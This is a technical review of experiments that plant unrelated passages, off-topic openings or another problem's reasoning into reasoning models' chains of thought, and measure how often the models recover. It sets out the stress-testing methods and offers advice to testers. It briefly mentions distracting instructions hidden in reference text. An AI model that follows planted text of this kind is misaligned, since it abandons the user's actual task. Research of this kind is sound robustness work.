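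Corrupting the last third of the chain of thought reduced accuracy by 76 percentage points, but most of this loss appears to have come from the answer line rather than the last few reasoning steps. When Garcia replaced only the answer line with neutral filler and repeated the test on 300 problems, corrupting the last third reduced accuracy by 4 points, from 96% to 92%.

A further experiment varied the reasoning and the answer line separately, with 300 problems in each condition:

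| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct reasoning** | 100% | 40% |
| **Wrong reasoning** | 95% | 2% |

A correct last line offset almost all of the effect of bad reasoning, much more than good reasoning offset the effect of a bad last line. The line's position also mattered. Qwen 2.5-7B followed a wrong answer 59% of the time when the answer came last, but only 2% of the time when it was in a header before the question.

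The effect extends beyond school maths and ordinary language models. On competition problems, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation fell from 69% to 6% when Garcia corrupted the last third of solutions that stated their answer, and from 54% to 51% when the answer was missing. The effect seems to weaken as models get larger. Given correct reasoning and a wrong last line, three 7-billion-parameter models followed the wrong line at least 98% of the time, compared with 30% for Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 and 1% for Qwen 2.5-32B.

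Garcia's models read a finished solution and had at most 640 tokens to reply. A model in a planting test can keep reasoning for thousands of tokens, so it has much more opportunity to work out the answer again. This probably doesn't confound a test that plants an encyclopedia passage near the start of a chain, because neither the passage nor the chain before it states an answer.

Accuracy is a less reliable measure of whether the model discarded the text when the text is planted late in the chain. The model may be able to copy an answer it has already written, which would keep accuracy high. If the tester replaces the step containing that answer, accuracy may fall because the answer is missing, whatever the planted text says. Either way, the result would be weak evidence of how the model deals with distraction.

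Planted text that contains its own answer can also make the score misleading. One of Yang and colleagues' full-length passages works through a question about photosynthesis and ends by choosing option C. A model that then answers C might have switched to the photosynthesis question, or it might only have repeated the last answer it saw. A tester can separate these by rerunning the test without the concluding line and by counting how many wrong answers match the planted one. The program that extracts the answers should also read only the response, or it may pick up the planted answer by mistake.

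Even filler can cause wrong answers. In one version, Garcia replaced the answer line with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." Qwen 2.5-7B then put a minus sign in front of 94 of its 100 answers. Anyone who plants a supposedly harmless control sentence should read the wrong answers before attributing them to distraction.

### Checking someone else's result

- Find out whether the score counts problems or single runs. If it is a majority score, look for the average as well.
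- See how the model does when it resumes an untouched chain. That, and not 100%, is the baseline.
- Check how often the model had to solve a problem before the tester included it, and whether unsolved problems are in the average.
- For multiple-choice questions, work out what guessing alone would score.
- Look for the token limit, the number of runs that reached it, and how the tester scored them.
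- Compare the mean and median change in length, and check that the count includes the response.
- Read the end of the planted text and the last step before it. If either one states an answer, ask for the result without that line.
- Read a few dozen transcripts if they are available, including some successes.

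## Results when one reasoning step is replaced by unrelated text

Von Recum and colleagues concluded that reasoning models are robust to all seven of their edits. Unrelated text, such as an encyclopedia passage or an off-topic opening, makes the chain longer, but most models still get the right answer on most problems. There are large exceptions, including one 32-billion-parameter model that failed in about half of its runs after a single off-topic sentence near the start of the chain.

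The nine models were five DeepSeek distillations (1.5 to 32 billion parameters), Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron-8B, Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, LG's EXAONE-Deep-32B and Alibaba's QwQ-32B.

### How often the models recovered

By the majority test, the paper reports near-perfect scores in most cases. Its appendix is more informative, because the entries there are probably shares of single continuations. Averaged over the nine models, they come to:

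| Planted text | Maths, at 0.1 | Maths, at 0.9 | Science, at 0.1 | Science, at 0.9 | Logic, at 0.1 | Logic, at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct step | 96.0% | 98.5% | 88.6% | 91.0% | 93.8% | 97.3% |
| Encyclopedia passage | 90.7% | 92.3% | 85.9% | 89.0% | 89.6% | 94.1% |
| Off-topic opening | 86.2% | 93.5% | 79.9% | 88.9% | 74.6% | 89.4% |

The first row is the study's closest equivalent to a baseline. Its science figure is already below 90% at the earliest insertion point, even though every model had solved every problem once. Unrelated text therefore can't be responsible for most of the science failures.

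The encyclopedia passage lowered scores by 2 to 6 percentage points compared with a correct step, and the drop was similar whether the passage came early or late. Scores after both the passage and the correct step were higher when the insertion came later, presumably because the model had solved more of the problem by then. The off-topic opening did clearly more damage when it came early. It lowered scores by about 10 points in maths, 9 in science and 19 in logic when inserted 10% of the way through the chain, but by only 5, 2 and 8 points at 90%. Paraphrasing the model's own reasoning had a similar pattern.

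It isn't clear why an early off-topic opening does so much harm. Models usually set out their task in the first few lines of a chain, so "Okay, so I need to" may look ordinary there and much stranger after two pages of algebra. That early, the model also has less of its own work to go back to.

In logic, the off-topic opening led to clearly lower scores than paraphrasing, although the paper singles out paraphrasing as the edit with the lowest scores. At 0.1, the models averaged 74.6% in logic after an off-topic opening and 88.9% after a paraphrase of their own reasoning. The two edits were about level in maths, and the paraphrase was slightly worse in science. A side experiment supports the logic result. Adding "Wait" after an early off-topic opening raised majority robustness in logic by 20.5 points on average, so the average without it can't have been above 79.5%.

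A wrong step did much less harm than an irrelevant one. In maths at 0.1, the models averaged 95.3% after a step that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had deliberately made wrong, less than one percentage point below their score after a correct step. A model that checks a wrong step will probably look at the question again because the step is about the problem, while a sentence about Roman aqueducts gives it no reason to do so.

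### Which models failed

EXAONE-Deep-32B did worst when the unrelated text came early. When the text replaced a step 10% of the way through the reasoning, the model reached the right answer in 48.7% of maths runs, 51.6% of science runs and 41.0% of logic runs. The smallest model in the study, the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation, did better in all three (82.5%, 75.3% and 55.8%). When the replacement came 90% of the way through, EXAONE was still right in only 80% to 86% of runs.

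EXAONE otherwise did well, scoring at least 98% in every subject after an early correct step, at least 97% after an early wrong one, and 90% to 93% after an early encyclopedia passage. Von Recum and colleagues also tested a wider set of models on BIG-Bench Mistake, in which a model has to locate the first wrong step in another model's finished chain. EXAONE located it 94.5% of the time in chains that track shuffled objects, a task that also appears in the logic set. So a model can be very good at checking reasoning and still follow a sentence that starts a new task. The paper notes EXAONE's result without explaining it.

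Two other models had the same problem, but less severely and mainly in logic. After an early off-topic opening, Llama-Nemotron-8B got 57.9% of logic runs right, compared with 90.9% after an encyclopedia passage. The 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation got 64.8%, which rose to 87.1% when the opening was inserted at 0.3 instead of 0.1. In maths, this model, which wrote "I think I went a bit off track there" in the example with the two-digit number, recovered from such openings over 90% of the time.

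QwQ-32B showed the reverse pattern. Off-topic openings hardly affected it in logic, where it scored at least 98.7% at every insertion point. In maths, however, it got only 84.7% of runs right after an encyclopedia passage inserted at 0.1, and 76.5% at 0.9. It scored about 99% after a correct step at every point, so the late drop wasn't due to hard problems. Science and logic showed no similar drop, and the published figures don't seem to be enough to explain the one in maths.

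The 1.5-billion-parameter distillation had the lowest scores overall. In logic at 0.1, it got 57.0% of runs right after an encyclopedia passage and 55.8% after an off-topic opening, compared with 64.6% after a correct step. Most of the shortfall was therefore present even without unrelated text, perhaps because the model had originally solved some of these problems by luck.

Larger models recovered more often overall, but size is a poor guide to how a particular model will handle a particular kind of text. The exceptions include EXAONE, one of the three largest models in the study, and the 7-billion-parameter distillation, which did much better than the 14-billion one on early off-topic openings in logic (89.5% against 64.8%).

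### Two different reactions

The printed examples suggest why the two texts have different effects. In the two-digit-number example, the 14-billion-parameter distilled model immediately rejected the paragraph about slavery, but followed the sentence about machine learning before returning to the problem.

The slavery paragraph sets no new task, but "I need to consider the various ways bias can be..." states a plan, and the obvious next sentence would carry it out. To recover, the model has to abandon a line of thought it has already started.

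The same model also wrote "Wait" after a correct step, but then immediately called the step correct and illustrated it with an example. An objection right after planted text may therefore be a reaction to any unfamiliar step. Only the text after the objection shows whether the model noticed that the planted text was off-topic.

These are single replies from one model at one insertion point. The paper presents them as typical but doesn't count how often each reaction occurred, and it includes no examples of failures. Failed replies from EXAONE would help show whether it wrote a whole essay on the planted topic or returned to the problem and got it wrong.

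### What recovery cost in length

Each figure below is the average change in the length of the chain, leaving out the planted text:

| Model | Correct step | Encyclopedia passage | Off-topic opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distillation, 1.5B | +14% | +665% | +146% |
| DeepSeek distillation, 7B | 0% | +124% | +21% |
| DeepSeek distillation, 8B | +5% | +57% | +32% |
| DeepSeek distillation, 14B | +1% | +54% | +22% |
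| DeepSeek distillation, 32B | +5% | +159% | +30% |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | +9% | +158% | +74% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | +404% | +625% | +441% |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | +6% | +53% | +61% |
| QwQ-32B | +8% | +167% | +35% |

The median model's chains grew by 158% after an encyclopedia passage and 35% after an off-topic opening. The means are much higher, at 229% and 96%, because of the 1.5-billion-parameter distillation and Phi. Seven of the nine models are below the mean in both cases. Without those two models, the means fall to 110% and 39%.

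The two outliers need different explanations. The small distillation's chains grew by only 14% after a correct step, so the encyclopedia passage itself caused a great deal of extra writing. Phi's chains grew to about five times their original length even after a correct step. Compared with that baseline, they were roughly 44% longer after an encyclopedia passage and 7% longer after an off-topic opening, which would put Phi among the less affected models.

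The encyclopedia passage made chains longer than the off-topic opening did for every model except EXAONE, even though the model in the example rejected the passage at once. Models may restart the whole problem after an abrupt interruption, or a few chains may have run on almost without end. Two chains in a hundred, each 17 times the original length, would be enough to produce the 32-point difference between the 14-billion-parameter distillation's two figures. Some runs with an off-topic opening may also have ended early because the model dealt with the planted topic and stopped, which would lower the average for that condition. Medians, and separate figures for right and wrong answers, would help to distinguish these explanations.

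The insertion point made little difference to how much the chains grew. Averaged over all nine models, they grew by 236% when an encyclopedia passage was inserted at 0.1 and by 239% at 0.9. At 0.9, however, a model had only about a tenth of its original chain left to write, so growth of 239% means it wrote about 25 times that much. At 0.1, it wrote less than four times the remaining part. The two outliers inflate both numbers, but models close to the end often seem to have written far more than their last few lines.

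### Handing the chain to another model

The side experiment that switched models at 0.3 tried three models in every combination:

| Model that began the chain | Continued by 1.5B distillation | Continued by 8B distillation | Continued by QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B distillation | 65.3% | 90.8% | 97.1% |
| 8B distillation | 67.5% | 94.0% | 98.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 67.1% | 93.8% | 99.3% |

These are majority scores. QwQ-32B scored about two points lower when continuing the weakest model's chains than when continuing its own, and the 8-billion-parameter distillation scored about three points lower.

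Von Recum and colleagues don't specify which problems or edits this experiment covers, but it probably pooled all seven edits. Averaging them on the logic problems at 0.3 gives 64.1%, 93.7% and 99.3% for the three models on their own chains, almost exactly the scores on the table's diagonal. Five of the seven edits were not unrelated text, so the experiment is decent evidence that a stronger model can rescue a damaged chain but weak evidence about distraction in particular. QwQ-32B may also have found the problems easy enough to solve again from the beginning.

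### Planting more than once

A model that reads many documents as it works could encounter irrelevant text repeatedly. The study tested repeated planting only with wrong steps rather than unrelated text. On the logic problems, starting at 0.3, the researchers planted up to five wrong steps and let the model write one paragraph between insertions.

The 1.5-billion-parameter distillation fell from 63.4% accuracy after one wrong step to 45.6% after five, and the 7-billion-parameter one fell from 94.2% to 84.9%. EXAONE and QwQ-32B both fell from 99.8% to 99.1%. Phi improved slightly, from 95.9% to 98.2%.

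This result does not reliably predict how models handle unrelated text. EXAONE tied for the best result here, but it got 58.9% of logic runs right when one off-topic opening was inserted at the same point. Repeated off-topic text might do more damage each time as it accumulates, or it might do less, because a model that has already written "that's a different topic" has an example in its own chain of how to respond.

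### Superfluous steps in a supplied solution

In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) tested 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, and found that irrelevant material had almost no effect on accuracy. They gave each model a school maths problem from GSM8K with a partial solution and asked it to finish. In one condition, the partial solution had superfluous remarks, written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, between its steps. Average accuracy was 97.8% with the clean solution and 97.4% with the padded one. The largest drop was six points, for the small Ministral 3B, and several models did slightly better with the padding.

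This test is much easier than it sounds, because the added remarks stay close to the subject of the problem, don't prompt the model to begin another task, and leave all the useful steps in place. In a question about the ages of Rachel and Leah, for example, the remarks cover the girls' birth years and Rachel's favourite number.

The "partial" solutions in the paper's examples also contain the final answer. The one about Rachel shows that she is 19, and one of the irrelevant remarks then gives 19 as her favourite number. Garcia found that models often copy an answer stated in a supplied solution, so they could be highly accurate here without filtering out the trivia. Even so, Ministral 8B failed one of these examples, answering 46 to a question about hockey goals. The padded solution gave the correct average, 92, and mentioned that Wayne Gretzky once scored 92 goals in a season.

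The more basic difference is that Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal put the solution in the prompt for the model to complete, and left the model's own chain of thought alone. A model can treat text in the prompt as someone else's work. In another condition, with a planted arithmetic error, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote that "the partial solution had a typo" and corrected it. Text planted in a model's own chain isn't marked as coming from someone else. However, putting the text in the prompt also works on closed models, whose chains outsiders can't edit.

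Wrong arithmetic was the most harmful change in this study, lowering average accuracy from 96.4% to 78.4%, and superfluous remarks were the least harmful. In the maths results of von Recum and colleagues, wrong steps were nearly harmless and off-topic openings did more damage. The models probably explain part of this difference, since the biggest losses from wrong arithmetic were in small models without long chains of thought in which to catch the error. The irrelevant text also differed, because a remark about Rachel's favourite number leaves the model on the same problem, while an off-topic opening gives it something else to do.

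## Results when the planted passage solves a different problem

A Wikipedia paragraph rarely stops a reasoning model from finishing its problem, but real reasoning about another problem often does. Yang and colleagues started chains of thought with such reasoning or other unhelpful text, and in the worst case a model lost 92% of its accuracy. Li and Goyal planted similar passages at several points in the chain, using maths problems that every model had solved in all eight attempts. The models then reached the right answer only 74.9% of the time. Both studies also found that some large models recovered less often than small ones, while von Recum and colleagues found that recovery generally improved with size.

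### Borrowed reasoning at the start of the chain

Yang and colleagues took 2,064 questions from five public sets: 1,172 school science questions (ARC Challenge), 500 maths problems (MATH-500), 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), 164 programming tasks (HumanEval) and 30 problems from a hard maths competition (AIME 2024). They had DeepSeek distillations solve these questions and collected 1,590 of the resulting chains. They then paired each question with a chain that a model had written for a different one, from the same set or another, so the reasoning for a problem about polynomials might begin with a passage about photosynthesis.

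The researchers used each borrowed chain both in full and cut to its first 10%, 33% or 66%. They always placed the passage at the start of the model's chain of thought.

For comparison, they planted three other kinds of unhelpful text. The first was the contentless rambling they had written by hand. The second was reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question, such as finding p(6) for a polynomial of degree 3 when the real task was to find p(8) for one of degree 5. The third was a failed attempt at the right question by the error-prone 1.5-billion-parameter distillation, which had failed at least once in five tries on 1,240 of the questions.

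Most of the results come from five distilled DeepSeek models, with 7, 8, 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers also tested the shortest passages on three sizes of s1.1, which learned to reason from worked examples, and three sizes of EXAONE Deep, which LG trained with reinforcement learning.

### Recognising the passage without recovering from it

Before planting anything, Yang and colleagues checked whether the models could tell that a passage was about the wrong question. They showed each model a question and a passage and asked whether the passage was a solution to that question or a different one. The models tended to solve the question themselves, even when told not to, so the researchers started every chain of thought with "Okay, so I need to figure out whether the thinking process provided", which kept the models on task.

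The large distillations almost always judged passages that solved a different problem correctly, and accuracy generally rose with model size. The 7-billion-parameter model did worst, partly because it still ignored the instructions and solved the question instead of judging the passage. This accounted for 89% of its errors on full-length passages and 40% on the shortest ones.

Every passage in this test was unhelpful, so a model that always answered "no" would have got a perfect score. To check for this, the researchers also showed the models chains that had solved the question correctly. The models accepted these much more reliably than they rejected failed attempts, so they probably don't have a general habit of saying "no". The check is inexact, however, because the models had to judge whether the passage had solved the question *correctly*, while in the main test they had to judge whether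 it had solved a different question.

The models were far worse at recovering. Without planted text, all five distillations averaged above 70% across the question sets. Every kind of planted text lowered these averages, and passages that solved a different problem were among the most harmful. The 92% loss is relative, so a model that started at 80% would have ended at about 6%. It is the largest loss for any model and any kind of passage, so it isn't typical.

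The models had more trouble recognising a slightly altered question than an unrelated one, yet a short passage about the altered question did less damage. A model that has started on p(6) when the question asks for p(8) is already working on polynomials and can recover by correcting a few details, whereas a passage about photosynthesis contains nothing that helps. Recovery therefore seems to depend on more than the ability to tell two questions apart.

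The two tests differ in more than where the passage appears, so the results don't establish that models lose the ability to recognize unrelated text inside their own chains. In the recognition test, a tester asks about the passage, and the forced opening commits the model to judging it. In the recovery test, the model gets no such question and has to continue directly from text about a different problem. To find out why a model fails to recover, a tester could let it continue from the planted passage for a while, then interrupt with the recognition question. If the model answered correctly but then resumed the wrong problem, it would be failing to act on what it knows. If it answered incorrectly, the passage would have changed what the model takes its question to be.

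### What the successes were made of

In the transcripts that Yang and colleagues read by hand, the 70-billion-parameter distilled model succeeded 30 times. In 16 of these cases it recognised the wrong question in its chain of thought, while nine successes came from its response and five from chance. In one of the 16, the model noticed that its question was about number theory, not geometry, but assumed the mistake was its own, writing, "I must have misread it."

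The proportions are rough because they come from only thirty successes. The 95% interval runs from about 7% to 34% for the share due to chance, and from about 17% to 48% for the share rescued by a fresh start in the response. Still, the proportions show how much an accuracy score can hide about how a model reached its correct answers. If a model scored 45% after planting and its successes divided up in the same way, recognition in the chain would account for 24 points, fresh starts in the response for 13.5, and chance for 7.5.

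The failures were more uniform. The model nearly always continued the planted reasoning and checked its steps, so a tester who counted phrases like "let me check" would have found many apparent self-corrections in runs that never addressed the original question.

The late rescues may be typical of the DeepSeek distillations. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 at the start of the chain. On school maths problems, three DeepSeek distillations (8 to 32 billion parameters) ended the chain with a wrong result but then gave the right answer in their response in 55% to 78% of cases. They openly corrected the error in fewer than 6%. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B openly corrected it in 42.7% of cases and reached the right answer only in its response in another 20.1%. On the harder MATH-500 problems, Qwen3-4B's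 figures were 81.9% and 10.8%.

Phan and colleagues take the silent recoveries as a sign that a model can detect an error without writing about it. Models still recovered when the researchers hid the question, so solving the problem again can't explain every recovery. Solving it again is a more plausible explanation when the planted passage solves a different problem, because the passage contains nothing about the real question and the model has to return to that question. In undisturbed runs, a wrong chain led to a right answer in at most 1.9% of cases, so this pattern is largely a reaction to planted text.

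This complicates comparisons between models, because two models can have the same accuracy after planting even if one notices the wrong question while reasoning and the other stays on it for the whole chain and starts over in its response. Yang and colleagues read transcripts only from their largest distilled model, so it isn't clear which the smaller models did more often.

### The smaller models' lead on short passages

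When the planted passage was the first tenth of a chain of thought for another problem, the smallest DeepSeek distillation scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. This probably understates the difference in recovery, because the smallest model also solved fewer questions without the passage. For example, if the smallest model fell from 75% to 52% and the largest from 85% to 40%, the smallest would have kept 69% of its accuracy and the largest 47%, a ratio of almost 1.5. Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions also hide some of the gap.

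The lead was smaller with passages of 33% and 66%, and with whole chains, models of all sizes did about equally badly. The first tenth of a chain usually introduces a question and does little work on it, so a model that follows it has to guess the rest of the question. Larger models may be better at continuing from so little, whereas a whole chain already ends in an answer and leaves nothing to continue. Yang and colleagues observed that larger models were more inclined to continue in line with short passages, but they didn't test why.

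Yang and colleagues saw the same tendency in s1.1 and EXAONE Deep, and across the question sets. They call it "non/inverse-scaling", meaning that larger models do either worse or no better than smaller ones. The comparison between the smallest and largest distillations also involves two base models, because DeepSeek built the 7-billion-parameter one on Alibaba's Qwen and the 70-billion-parameter one on Meta's Llama. Since all three model families show the tendency, this difference is unlikely to fully explain it.

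### The recoverability test

Li and Goyal let the model keep the first 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of its own chain before the planted passage. The passage was the first 20% of a chain that the same model had written for another question, so a model that follows that reasoning to its conclusion answers the wrong question. They joined the two with "Wait. Let me think", which makes the switch look like a change of mind. The recoverability score is the average of the results at the five insertion points.

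The main set contains 200 maths problems that all 15 models solved in eight out of eight attempts. The published scores differ in steps of half a percentage point, which is consistent with one continuation per problem at each point. A single score therefore has a standard error of up to 3.5 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

| Model | Undisturbed maths score | Recoverability, maths | Recoverability, coding |
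|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distillation, 1.5B | 47.5% | 60.6% | 40.6% |
| DeepSeek distillation, 8B | 54.1% | 81.4% | 56.1% |
| DeepMath-1.5B | 54.8% | 88.0% | 74.6% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 55.3% | 82.4% | 65.1% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 59.2% | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9% | 98.4% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek distillation, 7B | 64.6% | 73.5% | 54.5% |
| LIMO-32B | 67.3% | 29.3% | not tested |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 72.1% | 85.6% | 74.9% |
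| DeepSeek distillation, 32B | 72.3% | 69.8% | 40.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.1% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 80.5% | 79.7% | 47.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.0% | 71.8% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 81.1% | 87.8% | 59.6% |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6% | 33.4% | 43.0% |

The undisturbed scores are averages over five maths benchmarks totalling 1,507 questions. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest undisturbed score but recovered in only a third of its runs, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B almost always recovered. Average recoverability was 74.9% in maths and 59.1% in coding.

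Problem difficulty can't explain the large models' low maths scores. Even the 1.5-billion-parameter models solved all 200 problems every time, so a 32-billion-parameter model should find them easy. Difficulty matters more on a second set, which Li and Goyal chose separately for each model and which included problems that model solved only some of the time. The average score on this set was 53.8%.

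Something about AM-Thinking-32B and LIMO-32B themselves, rather than the length of the passages, seems to make them follow planted reasoning. In the original test, each passage is a fixed fraction of one of the model's own chains, so a model that writes longer chains has to recover from more text. But in the control with other models' passages, AM-Thinking-32B scored 33.9% and LIMO-32B 25.2%, close to their original scores. The smallest DeepSeek distillation changed the most, rising from 60.6% to 68.8%.

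### Whether larger models are really worse

The breakdown by insertion point goes a long way towards settling the disagreement about size. The following table averages the maths scores from Li and Goyal by model size, with the two weakest models in a row of their own:

| Models | At the start | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five models, 1.5B to 1.7B | 72.6% | 88.6% | 87.8% | 88.5% | 87.1% |
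| Four models, 7B to 8B | 66.6% | 83.5% | 85.4% | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| QwQ-32B, Qwen3-32B and the 32B DeepSeek distillation | 35.5% | 74.8% | 84.5% | 86.7% | 87.3% |
| LIMO-32B and AM-Thinking-32B | 17.3% | 29.0% | 36.3% | 36.8% | 37.5% |

At the very start of the chain, the smallest models beat the three ordinary 32-billion-parameter models by 37 points. The gap is 14 points at 20% and about 3 at 40%, and by 80% it has gone. LIMO-32B and AM-Thinking-32B stay far behind throughout. (The table leaves out Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only about 3 of its 30 billion parameters for each token. It scored 68.0% at the start, much like the smaller models.)

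Yang and colleagues planted their text only at the start, where large models do worst. Von Recum and colleagues always left the model at least the first few lines of its own reasoning, and found that larger models generally recovered better. Li and Goyal's data show both patterns in the DeepSeek distillations built on Qwen. With text planted at the start, the models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters scored 44.0%, 48.5% and 21.0%. With text planted 80% of the way through the reasoning, they scored 62.0%, 80.5% and 88.5%.

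Averaged over the four later insertion points, the 15 models still failed on about 20% of problems they had always solved before, so the effect isn't an artifact of planting the passage at the start. Von Recum and colleagues object that planting at the start is "less realistic" and closer to an attack through the prompt, since it uses none of the model's own reasoning. This objection is fair for a model that reads a web page halfway through its work.

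The Qwen3 family fits this account less well. The models with 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters scored 97.0%, 71.0% and 32.5% at the start and 98.0%, 89.5% and 82.5% at 80%. The smallest model still led at 80%, but by much less. Alibaba used reinforcement learning for the 32-billion-parameter model and distilled the two smaller ones from larger Qwen3 models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of training.

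OpenThinker3 allows a better-controlled comparison, because both sizes were trained on the same 1.2 million examples generated by QwQ-32B. The 1.5-billion-parameter model recovered more often than the 7-billion-parameter model in maths (95.2% against 85.6%) and slightly more often in coding (78.2% against 74.9%). This is modest support for an effect of size itself, since it comes from a single pair of small models.

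In coding, larger models did worse even when scores were averaged over all insertion points. The five smallest models averaged 67%, the four with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged 63%, and the four tested models with 32 billion averaged 45%. AM-Thinking-32B scored 43.0%, close to the other three 32-billion-parameter models, so its unusual weakness appears to be confined to maths. It isn't clear whether the coding gap also closes later in the chain.

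Longer passages also reduced the small models' advantage, much as Yang and colleagues found. Li and Goyal doubled the passages' length to 40% of a chain, using the separate problem sets for each model and the first four insertion points. The five smallest models lost 7 points on average, and the five with 32 billion parameters lost 1. The smallest DeepSeek distillation fell from 36.1% to 22.3%, while the 32-billion-parameter one went from 39.4% to 39.7%. However, Qwen3-1.7B did just as well with the longer passages.

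Overall, among the open models of 2025, larger ones were more easily misled by a short piece of reasoning planted at the very start of the chain. Once a model had done a fair amount of its own work, size made little difference in maths, apart from two models that recovered badly everywhere.

### Benchmark scores as a guide

Li and Goyal's data fit the reading that benchmark scores predict very little about recovery. This is simpler than their own description of models with strong benchmark scores as often more fragile. Across the 15 models, the correlation between the undisturbed maths score and recoverability is −0.20, or 0.03 without LIMO-32B and AM-Thinking-32B. In coding it is −0.39, which could easily arise by chance with only 14 models.

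Recovery rates vary widely among models of the same size. The five with 32 billion parameters range from 29.3% to 79.7% in maths, and the four with 1.5 billion from 60.6% to 95.2%. DeepMath-1.5B and DeepScaleR-1.5B, which are versions of the smallest DeepSeek distillation with further reinforcement learning, each had recovery rates over 20 percentage points higher than the original. Training evidently has a large effect on recovery, and someone choosing between models would learn more from running the test than from their size or benchmark scores.

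*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) reports a similar result with misleading openings that address the right question. Every model lost accuracy as the opening got longer. One of the trained models declined much more sharply than the base model, even though its overall accuracy was similar to that of models that declined less.

### Size and other kinds of disruption

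Size helps more when the planted text addresses the right problem but contains a mistake. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal gave models partial solutions to complete and measured the fraction of its accuracy that each model kept. That fraction rose by 0.194 for every tenfold increase in model size when the solution contained wrong arithmetic. It rose by only 0.006 when the solution contained superfluous remarks, since even small models mostly ignored those. The slopes are approximate because the researchers had to guess the sizes of the closed models. Size may matter more for wrong arithmetic because catching it takes arithmetic skill, which larger models usually have, while abandoning sound reasoning about photosynthesis requires a model to stop doing something it does well.

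Larger models also did worse when the distracting text was outside the chain of thought. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) put distracting instructions into reference text that accompanied a task. With reasoning turned off, the average pass rate in the Qwen3 family fell from 66.0% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 37.6% for the 235-billion-parameter model. As with short passages, the larger models more readily took up a task that the text seemed to set.

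Turning reasoning on made the Qwen3 models with up to about 32 billion parameters worse at this test, except for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. Reasoning helped the larger mixture-of-experts models. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Li and Goyal tested a model with more than 70 billion parameters, so the decline they found may not continue in much larger models.

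## What brings a model back to its question

Von Recum and colleagues report that models nearly always recover from an unrelated step, while Yang and colleagues and Li and Goyal report large losses. Their tests differ in at least five ways:

| | von Recum and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Li and Goyal | Tested directly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion point | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0 | 0 to 0.8 | Yes |
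| Model's own reasoning before the text | Usually a few lines or more | None | None, up to 80% of the chain | Partly, by keeping the first paragraph |
| Length of the text | A sentence or a paragraph | A tenth of a chain, up to a whole one | A fifth of a chain, or two-fifths | Yes |
| Voice | Impersonal or first person | First person | First person, after "Wait. Let me think" | No |
| Score | Share of problems with at least 5 of 8 runs right | Accuracy on all questions, solvable or not | Share of runs right, on solvable problems | No |

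Five models appear in both the first and the third study: QwQ-32B and the DeepSeek distillations with 1.5, 7, 8 and 32 billion parameters. Their results can be compared more closely, using averages over single runs in maths instead of majority scores. After an off-topic opening, they were right in 92% of runs at insertion point 0.1 and 93% at 0.3. After a passage about a different problem, they were right in 75% of runs when it was inserted at 0.2 and 46% when it came at the very start.

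A gap of about 18 points remains even when the scoring and the insertion point roughly match. It probably comes from the passage itself, which is much longer than an off-topic opening and gives the model a sound line of reasoning to continue. Harder problems are unlikely to explain it, because Li and Goyal filtered theirs more strictly. Moving the passage from 0.2 to the very start lowers these models' scores by another 29 points, which is the larger part of the disagreement.

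Doubling the planted passage from one-fifth to two-fifths of a chain lowered average recovery by 4 points, so length has only a modest effect within that range. This result doesn't show how recovery changes between one sentence and a fifth of a chain, which is the difference that matters most here.

### Keeping the first paragraph

Most of the protection that a model gets from its own reasoning comes from the first fifth of the chain. Li and Goyal found this surprising, because models do little problem-solving there and mostly restate the question. They suspected that the restatement anchors the later reasoning. To test this, they repeated the experiment but kept the first paragraph of the model's original chain. Averaged over the 15 models, the recovery rates were:

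| | At the start | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 55.9% | 76.7% | 80.0% | 80.6% | 81.1% |
| First paragraph kept | 84.5% | 87.4% | 89.2% | 91.0% | 78.7% |

With the insertion at the start, the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation rose from 21.0% to 74.5%. The paper reports that every model except LIMO-32B and AM-Thinking-32B now exceeded 83.5% on average across all insertion points, but its table lists QwQ-32B at 79.0% and Qwen3-32B at exactly 83.5%. LIMO-32B and AM-Thinking-32B roughly doubled their scores but still recovered in only 57% of runs.

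The rest of the table is harder to explain. By 20%, the model's own reasoning should normally include its first paragraph already, so keeping that paragraph should have changed nothing. Yet scores rose by about 10 points at 20%, 40% and 60%, while at 80%, 11 of the 15 models did worse, and Qwen3-30B-A3B fell from 95.5% to 66.0%. Something else must have differed between the two versions of the test. If that difference also added 10 points at the start, the first paragraph still accounts for about 19 of the 29 points gained there.

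The kept paragraph restates the question, but it also gives the model some of its own writing to return to and moves the planted passage away from the start of the chain. A tester could separate these effects by keeping an equally long paragraph that doesn't mention the question, or by writing the restatement for the model. Without such a control, the anchoring explanation is plausible but unproven.

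None of the three studies measured how much their models attended to the question, either in runs that recovered or in runs that didn't. They therefore leave open whether models drift because they attend less to the question as the chain grows. That explanation would fit with models recovering after a restatement, which may help by putting the question closer to the text the model is writing.

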